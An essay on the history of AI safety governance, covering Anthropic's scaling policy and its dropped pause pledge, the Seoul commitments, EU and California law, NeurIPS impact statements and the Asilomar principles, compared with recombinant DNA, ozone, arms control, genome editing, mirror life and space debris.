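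Anthropic's executives did much of the design. Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, while a co-founder had spent half of theirs, and that he had written several drafts from scratch. He also said he had come up with its central idea, a series of "AI safety levels" loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level set out the safeguards required for models with certain abilities. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements. The board approved the policy and kept the right to change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

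The British government is the most plausible rival source. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new unit in the technology ministry, announced on 7 September that it would work with ARC's team on assessing risks before the summit. Anthropic published twelve days later. METR noted that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and a California state senator had already discussed responsible scaling. Anthropic acknowledged government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States alongside ARC's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, welcomed the government's support for such policies.

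Britain may well have influenced the timing, because a summit in November gave companies a reason to have something to show, but it is a less likely source of the content. If Amodei's three months ran up to publication, drafting began around June, when the Taskforce's chairman arrived and found only one frontier AI researcher in the ministry. The government then put Christiano, who had done the most to develop the idea, on the Taskforce's advisory board, so the officials were partly learning from him.

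The pause pledge also had some influence within the safety movement, where many people wanted a general halt to AI development. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post from October 2023, argued that campaigners for a halt had no coherent policy, while scaling policies were a concrete proposal that needed public support. METR had designed the policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Some readers feared that companies would offer them in place of laws. Although nobody could have ordered it to do so, METR revised its page on 26 October to make clear that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation and that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

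### The Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Along with Anthropic, they were the only companies with detailed policies before that month's AI summit in Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), recognisably derives from the 2023 proposal. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. The governments added a role for themselves by having companies take advice on their thresholds from trusted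 outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. They also gave each company until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework.

The deadline is the best evidence in this history that office holders changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published frameworks in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft. Some might have published eventually without a summit, but it is hard to believe that all six would have picked the same month. The governments also brought in companies from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, where METR and its allies had less influence.

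Compliance was still patchy. Four more companies joined later, making twenty, and in December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that had published no such policy. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written about AI that runs on its own devices. Only eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had all promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but their policies included no such conditions, and no government punished any of them.

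Governments did not fully keep their promises either. The UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risk, but they had produced none by the end of the French summit.

### What Europe and California made binding

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's AI Office had asked independent experts to draft it, in consultation with companies and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Nitarshan Rajkumar as a vice-chair. Both had been involved in the British Taskforce, where Rajkumar was the ministry's only frontier AI researcher. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

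In the code, the thresholds became "systemic risk tiers". Signatories must define these tiers in measurable terms, and at least one tier must be beyond what their model can already do. They also commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must be able to justify that judgement to the AI Office. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act duties that the code helps companies meet apply whether or not they sign.

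Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, two years and ten days after Anthropic's first policy. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. Because of the words "comply with", a company that ignores its own framework has risked a penalty as well as bad publicity since the start of 2026. But the statute does not set the thresholds or require a company to stop when a model crosses one.

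Anthropic (2026) claims that the principles behind the companies' voluntary policies helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise calls such frameworks a foundation for these laws. Neither source is disinterested, but the texts support them, because the same structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards appears in both METR's proposal and the laws. Legislators could have started from licences, insurance or strict liability, as they have for other industries.

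### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

The pledge to pause weakened in stages. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets a reader follow the amendments.

In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to make a case that a model was still far from the danger thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without help had previously triggered stricter safeguards, but now led only to further investigation. ARC's team, which had advised on the original tests, specialised in this ability. The company had therefore overruled its advisers' best-known concern once it thought it understood the risk better.

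In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Two months later it activated the safeguards for its third level, shortly after narrowing them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which included the narrower safeguards, still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

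Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional commitment. Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

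Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, though neither is likely in a tight race. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold the model back until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, and it cannot yet make an equally strong case for its own.

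METR had foreseen the difficulty in its 2023 proposal, which suggested that a developer might reserve the right to keep scaling if its rivals' conduct created an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Version 3.0 has a milder counterpart. If competitors' behaviour plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report that justifies it. The informal drafters had therefore supplied both the pledge and a rough design for an exception to it.

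They had no say in whether the company took it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying it out) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it did not break its own procedure. But a promise to stop is worth little if the company can withdraw it because stopping has become costly.

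California's law did not protect the pledge to pause. No law had required Anthropic to make it, and the company meets its statutory duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next training run by six weeks and suspended the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that more than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects. Anthropic thus delayed more after dropping its pledge than it is publicly known to have done while the pledge was in force.

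This fits well with an explanation based on shared belief. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he has said much the same for years. But outside pressure had also grown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. She also reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the pause may have cost investors less than it appeared.

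This history supports the network view of how norms originate, because Anthropic named a source that had no authority over it. It supports the office view of how norms are spread, enforced and repealed, because ministers set the deadline, legislators attached the penalty and a board removed the pledge. The elite view is also consistent with this history, because Christiano and Karnofsky had close ties to Anthropic. However, the pledge's removal counts against a single elite, because a group that controlled both channels should have been able to keep a pledge its own members had devised.

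### Whether companies keep their word

Anthropic's change of mind would matter less if companies generally kept their remaining promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments that companies made to President Biden in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These low marks partly reflect secrecy, because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it also scores zero, but the public still cannot rely on commitments that outsiders can't check.

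Disputes about particular promises have been hard to resolve for a similar reason. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full information about its safety tests. The company said it was honouring the commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has replaced many of its commitments with public goals and grades its own progress towards them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company had built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders who had taken part in the company's reward scheme for finding such flaws. That target is specific and checkable,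 but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and marked the result. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy after 3.0 by November 2026, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its commitments must first establish which version was in force.

### The NeurIPS broader-impact statement

In March 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and eleven colleagues published *It's Time to Do Something*. They belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. They complained that computing papers advertised the benefits of new technology and ignored the harm, and they proposed that peer reviewers insist on a discussion of both. The academy had no authority over any conference, but the proposal required no new institution because reviewers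 already decide what gets published.

Nearly two years later NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, adopted something similar. Its 2020 call for papers required every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The programme chairs had the power to impose this on thousands of authors at once, but they used this power gently. They said that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that anyone submitting theoretical work could declare that they foresaw no consequences. A separate ethics review led to the rejection of four papers out of more than 9,000.

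How much Hecht influenced the chairs is uncertain. The resemblance is close, and researchers on AI governance usually treat his group's proposal as the forerunner. But the US National Science Foundation had asked grant applicants about "broader impacts" since the 1990s, and many NeurIPS authors had filled in its forms. The chairs could have borrowed the idea, and certainly the name, from the foundation.

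An informal network helped spell out what the requirement meant. The conference offered little guidance, so Carolyn Ashurst and several colleagues connected with GovAI published an unofficial guide to writing the statements. The group included Anderljung, later a vice-chair for the European code, and Toby Shevlane, who went on to lead the paper on evaluating models for extreme risks.

Researchers then studied the statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* (Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300. Authors discussed topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but they differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better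 incentives, clearer expectations and more open discussion of what authors write. Neither study could show whether anyone had changed or abandoned a project, because a statement written just before a deadline describes work that is already finished.

The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 new chairs replaced it with a checklist on which authors answered many questions about methods and data, and one about whether they had discussed possible negative effects. They could answer no and explain why. The chairs also published ethics guidelines and expanded the ethics review. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu et al., 2022) examined 231 impact statements from 2021 and found that some authors took responsibility for preventing harm while others left it to somebody else. The conference later began rejecting papers that lacked a checklist,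 though authors could still answer that the question on social impact did not apply.

This sequence strongly supports the office view of what makes a norm hold. The proposal had little visible effect for almost two years. It became near-universal practice at the conference when the chairs required it, and the separate statement stopped being compulsory when their successors changed the form. The remaining objection is that programme chairs are volunteers drawn from the research community for a year, and they depend on the goodwill of the people they regulate. On that reading, the community was trying out a rule on itself, and the chairs withdrew the original version because their peers had never quite accepted it.

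### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited more than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers had collected proposed principles from earlier reports. Participants revised them in small groups and voted, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported. The final 23 principles covered research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues.

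Thousands of people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Some of the principles were quite demanding: developers were to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and systems able to improve or copy themselves recursively were to be strictly controlled. But the list did not name anyone to decide whether a developer had cut corners. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles in 2018, but the resolution created no duties either.

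Nobody seems to have measured whether signatories behaved differently from comparable people who did not sign. The closest evidence concerns a different code, the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Some participants read the code first, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the others. The experiment tested the effect of reading one document once, so it cannot exclude slower effects, but it gives no reason to expect a list of principles alone to change behavior much.

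One of the institute's principles holds that catastrophic risks require planning in proportion to their expected impact. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, a panel of experts graded seven AI companies, including Altman's and Hassabis's, and none got better than a D for its planning on existential safety. The grades reflect the judgement of reviewers chosen by the institute, which is a campaigning organisation, but they hardly suggest that signing the principles had bound anybody.

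A principle can also reappear years later without anyone mentioning it. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News. The signatories had wanted this kind of control on recursive self-improvement. But nine years had passed and the company had more immediate reasons, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the principle influenced the decision.

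Asilomar therefore supports the office view, since it shows what happens to a norm that nobody has the power to apply. A defender of networks can answer that the conference was never meant to bind anyone. It made extreme risks a respectable topic for well-known AI researchers and introduced many of them to one another, and Haas would expect such influence to appear later, in other documents. Bengio, who signed the principles, was drafting rules for the European Commission seven years later. The hypothesis that the conference shaped later documents in this way is reasonable, but testing it would take evidence about individuals.

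### The three histories compared

| | Frontier safety policies | NeurIPS impact statement | Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | ARC's evaluation team, 2023 | Hecht and colleagues, 2018 | Conference participants, 2017 |
| Adopter | Company boards, then governments | Programme chairs, 2020 | Individual signatories |
| Sanction | None until the laws of 2025 and 2026, then fines | Possible rejection, rarely used | None |
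| Compliance | Twelve of twenty Seoul signatories had published policies by December 2025 | Nearly all accepted papers in 2020, often in general terms | Unmeasured |
| Reversal | Anthropic's board removed the pause pledge in 2026 | New chairs substituted a checklist in 2021 | None, as there was nothing to repeal |

In all three cases, the proposal came from people who could not impose it. The safety policies and the NeurIPS statement changed behaviour most visibly once someone in a formal office set a deadline or a condition of entry. Nobody did this for the Asilomar principles, and their effect remains unmeasured. But formal backing did not make a norm permanent, because whoever held the offices that gave the NeurIPS statement and Anthropic's pledge their force could also withdraw them.

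The evidence that networks originate norms is weaker than three cases out of three suggests. All three became well known as initiatives of the research community, which is why so many documents about them survive. A norm that began with an insurer's contract or a procurement officer's form would be harder to find, and few people would think to call it an AI safety norm. The three cases also leave out proposals that no office holder ever took up. The research community has produced many of these, and including them would make the power to adopt look more decisive than the ability to propose.

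## What other sciences show: recombinant DNA, ozone, arms control, genome editing and mirror life

AI safety norms are so recent that nobody knows which of them will last. In some other fields, scientists first called for rules at least fifty years ago, so historians have had time to compare what the scientists asked for with what governments and companies did.

### Recombinant DNA

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, where it replicated and still worked. Biologists could now move genes between species. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that several people at a conference that year asked Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, to deal with the possible dangers.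 Handler turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

In a public letter that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues urged scientists not to start two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One type would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

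The eleven signatories wrote the letter as an official committee of the academy, with the endorsement of its life sciences assembly, though people often remember it as a spontaneous act of self-restraint by private scientists. The academy could not forbid an experiment, but its backing gave the letter more weight than the opinion of eleven individuals would have had. The academy contributed little else. According to Time's *Doomsday*, it "bounced the problem right back" to the molecular biologists by putting Berg in charge.

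Time also reports the best evidence that the letter made a difference. Some of the scientists who had asked for the new plasmids (rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria) were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. Some of them would probably have gone ahead without the letter. As far as anyone knows, all scientists respected the pause, although no law required it.

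About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. A central question was whether to end the pause, according to their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that researchers should continue to put off the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, had already set up an advisory committee at the request of Berg's group. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. These were stricter in some respects than the Asilomar recommendations, and a university that ignored them could lose its NIH money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients abroad without his university's approval and lost several grants as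 a result.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Most promised to comply, and Congress considered extending the rules to them but never did. In 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including commercial ones.

This history fits the network view of how norms originate, since biologists identified the danger, wrote the first rule and obeyed it before any official acted. But they were asking people they mostly knew to wait a few months. The permanent rules would have set some laboratories back years, and those rules relied on a funder that could punish disobedience.

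### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers with influencing the timing and strictness of controls on CFCs. Members gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them develop their policies. Haas thought their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation facing every other government and company.

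Many members of this community held offices. A chart of its membership, UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina and Rowland alongside scientists at NASA and two senior State Department officials, including Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If he counts as a member, almost anything the United States achieved at Montreal counts as the community's influence. To separate the two channels, a historian would have to find out whether another negotiator, given the same scientific briefings, would have pushed as hard.

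The main rival explanation is that industry deserves the credit. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies had "technological power", because governments could ban CFCs only as fast as chemical firms found replacements. Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves. DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it revived the research and broke with the rest of the industry by supporting an international limit on the growth of emissions. Many observers suspected that it hoped to sell the replacements.

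Company strategies also influenced how governments wanted to strengthen the treaty. DuPont invested in both HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. The British company ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. According to Falkner, this helps explain why European governments came to favour an early end to HCFCs while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, held back.

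The commercial explanation is less convincing for DuPont's first change of position, its 1986 endorsement of international limits. DuPont had a lead in research at the time but no finished replacement for a major use, since even in 1988 the industry did not expect to produce the main HFC refrigerant on a commercial scale before 1993. Falkner himself attributes the change partly to growing scientific evidence.

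DuPont's next change of position is more revealing. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the heavily populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had served on the panel. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. Its commercial interests can hardly have changed much in those three weeks, so the new findings probably determined the timing, though the prospect of selling substitutes made the decision easier.

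### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Many people found it strange that a government would promise not to defend its own cities. The argument for these limits came from American strategists and physicists, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the air force. They reasoned that if one country could protect itself, its rival would fear losing the ability to retaliate, so the rival would build more missiles and might fire them first in a crisis.

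Adler traced this idea through three steps. American experts developed it, the government chose it over rival ideas as a basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union. The second step depended on offices. President Eisenhower created a science advisory committee in 1957, and the Kennedy administration brought strategists into government. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the theory, could publish a book about it, but he needed people in the Pentagon and the White House to make it policy.

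Informal meetings helped with the third step. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At a meeting in India in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence affected the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group met for ten years from 1965. The Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, so even this informal network depended on formal offices. This may have made the meetings more useful, since participants whom the Soviet government trusted could take American arguments home.

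In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin indignantly refused. Within a few years Soviet negotiators were pressing for such a limit. Adler's account predicts this reversal, but other motives can also explain it. He acknowledges that Soviet leaders feared America's technical lead, wanted recognition as equals and hoped to save money.

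Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, puts more weight on bargaining and domestic politics. President Nixon wanted a missile defence system partly so that he could trade it for limits on Soviet missiles. In August 1969, amid the backlash against the Vietnam War, his programme passed the Senate by a single vote, which suggested that Congress would not pay for many more weapons. The Soviets most wanted to restrict American defences. Nixon needed a diplomatic success, and in May 1971 he agreed to a treaty on defences together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. He presented the result to Congress in the language of the arms control theorists but privately shared many of his critics' doubts about it.

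Scientists probably influenced the Senate vote too. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed the system. They gave the Senate technical reasons to vote against a system that many senators already disliked because of its cost and the war. On this reading, expert opinion weakened Nixon's position at home even if it never convinced him.

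The experts also got only part of what they wanted. Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued about the number of weapons while neglecting changes, such as greater accuracy, that could make a surprise attack more tempting. Cameron argues that American governments kept improving their weapons to reassure allies and critics at home. The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew despite the objections of many arms control experts.

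### Genome editing

Gene-editing scientists had the example of recombinant DNA in mind when they tried to agree on limits. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to alter the DNA of human embryos, and any resulting child could pass the changes on to descendants. That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter. The organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies using edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

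In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Scientists condemned him almost at once, but the norm they were defending had not stopped him. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none spoke out publicly. A group that relies on trust and reputation may be bad at reporting its own members.

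The consensus was also less clear than the reaction to He's announcement suggested. In 2017 a committee of the American academies had concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions. He's work met few of those conditions, since there are well-established ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. But the report's more permissive tone allowed him to cite it in his defence.

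China had prohibited such pregnancies in its fertility clinic rules since 2003, but the penalties were weak. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos specifically, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The amendment took effect in March 2021. In the United States, Congress had used its control of the budget since the end of 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial.

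Nobody is publicly known to have repeated He's experiment. The threat of prison may have deterred some people, but most researchers already thought the experiment was wrong, so the absence of new cases does not show how much the law contributed. He's experiment does show that a norm is weak when it needs everyone's cooperation, since one determined researcher with access to embryos and a willing clinic was enough to break it.

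### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who study the question think making one would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support the work. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to digest them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

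Some signatories had a stake in the research. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. Her change of mind is better evidence of persuasion than the agreement of people who never wanted to build one.

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that has arranged meetings about the warning, has received money from Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Open Philanthropy also paid for much early AI safety research, which lends some support to the suspicion that one small elite chooses which dangers to publicise. But immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates helped write the warning, and a grant does not explain why people with such different expertise found the danger credible.

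By the start of 2026, official bodies had mostly offered advice. In 2025 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. It cannot compel governments to adopt one, and no country was known to have passed a law specifically against mirror bacteria. The scientists' request has been easy to follow so far, because few laboratories were working towards a mirror cell and none was close to finishing one. Drug companies already study mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, and the request may become harder to follow if those companies find a use for whole mirror cells.

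### Space debris and the value of cohesion

The older cases do not explain why some groups of experts have more influence than others. Cross proposed that a group whose members know one another well and share professional standards will usually persuade officials better than a divided one. In her model, this cohesion matters more than how expert the group is or whether it belongs to a government. Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, used Cross's model to study the debris that old rockets and satellites leave in orbit.

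Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that collisions between satellites would produce fragments that would cause more collisions. The next year Luboš Perek, a Czechoslovak astronomer who directed the United Nations office for outer space, presented a study of the problem there. He also belonged to two non-governmental associations of space experts. Both associations and a third submitted studies and organised symposia for delegates, but the problem did not become a regular item on the relevant UN subcommittee's agenda until 1994.

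The associations wanted countries to stop creating debris and to remove what was already there. In 2002 the subcommittee handed the technical work to the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a body of government space agencies. The committee dealt only with preventing new debris. Perek later told Machoň that this was because the agencies expected governments to object to removal, which would have been expensive and might have disrupted military operations. In 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed guidelines on prevention, which were not legally binding.

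This outcome fits the model poorly. Machoň judged cohesion by common culture, the selection of members and the frequency of meetings. The government body prevailed even though it only partly met the criterion on selection, while the three associations met all his criteria. He acknowledges in his conclusion that whether a group is official seems to matter after all. He also accepts that records of meetings cannot prove who caused a decision. His measure of cohesion is also rather generous, since it counts a shared logo as a sign of common culture.

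Arms control is another difficult case for the cohesion hypothesis. Adler described the American strategists as several factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals, and they still achieved a treaty. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) examined two European Union security agencies whose senior experts did not form an epistemic community, so an official post does not by itself make experts a cohesive group. Only a comparison of many groups, including unsuccessful ones, could show that cohesion gives experts influence.

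### How long adoption took

| Case | Proposer | Adopting office | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's academy committee, 1974 | NIH, 1976 | 2 years | Scientists observed the pause; NIH could then withdraw grants from rule-breakers |
| Ozone | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Governments at Montreal, 1987 | 13 years | Later revisions almost ended CFC production |
| Missile defence | American strategists and physicists, around 1960 | US and Soviet governments, 1972 | About 12 years | Limits on both sides until the US withdrew in 2002 |
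| Genome editing | Summit organisers, 2015 | China's legislature, with effect from 2021 | Over 5 years | Three edited children born before the new law; no confirmed cases since |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists, 2024 | None with binding powers by the start of 2026 | Not yet known | At least one researcher abandoned a project |
| Space debris | Kessler and Cour-Palais, 1978 | UN General Assembly, 2007 | 29 years | Voluntary guidelines on new debris; no duty to remove old debris |

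The delays are only a rough guide, because they depend on which adoption is counted. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and China had a weak rule on edited embryos before the 2015 summit. The delay was shortest for recombinant DNA, where a single agency funded many of the people it needed to control, and much longer where governments negotiated with each other.

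Experts seem to have had more influence over whether an issue received attention than over how much anyone would sacrifice to deal with it. Several studies that Cross reviewed similarly found that experts were most persuasive early on, when they could influence the terms of the debate and nobody yet knew what a change of policy would cost. In the debris case, experts put the problem on the agenda and then lost the argument over removal, the expensive part.

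### The problem of famous successes

Most of these cases are famous because action followed. When nobody acts on scientists' warnings, there is no treaty to study and often no archive in which to look for their influence. Anthony Zito, whose work Cross reviewed, admitted to choosing a case in which experts were likely to matter.

Suppose a hundred groups of experts each ask for a new rule and ten of them get it. If historians study eight of the ten successes but only three of the ninety failures, experts will appear to have succeeded in eight cases out of eleven, or 73%, when the true rate is 10%. Adding more famous cases would not correct the error if historians kept choosing them the same way.

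Some earlier attempts by scientists to influence nuclear weapons policy failed. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition apparently never reached him. The following year, scientists helped develop an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. These physicists had at least as much prestige as the strategists of the 1960s, so expertise and prestige alone cannot explain why the strategists succeeded and the physicists did not. By 1972 both governments had their own reasons to want an agreement.

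Failures can be over-represented too. He Jiankui is famous because he broke the norm, and nobody counts the scientists who considered editing an embryo and decided against it. The genome editing case therefore probably makes informal agreement look weaker than it is, just as the ozone case makes expert persuasion look stronger than it is.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference between AI and recombinant DNA is who controls the research. Berg and his co-signatories ran their own laboratories, so they could stop the experiments themselves, and most of their American colleagues depended on public grants. Private companies build the most capable AI models with their own money, computers and staff. A researcher at one of these companies can sign a letter but cannot pause a training run without management's agreement, and no public funder can stop the run by withdrawing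 a grant.

Ozone looks like a closer match in industry structure, because a few large companies dominated CFC production and one of them could change the whole negotiation. But CFCs made up only a small part of DuPont's business, and the company could hope to sell replacements to the same customers. Advanced AI is the main business of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and has no obvious substitute, so a strict limit would cost such a company far more than the end of CFCs cost DuPont.

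AI risk is also harder to measure than ozone loss was. By 1988, atmospheric scientists could show DuPont measurements of ozone loss that had already happened, whereas a test of an AI model does not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Expert agreement may therefore be harder to reach, and a company that dislikes the conclusion will more easily find a qualified person who disputes it.

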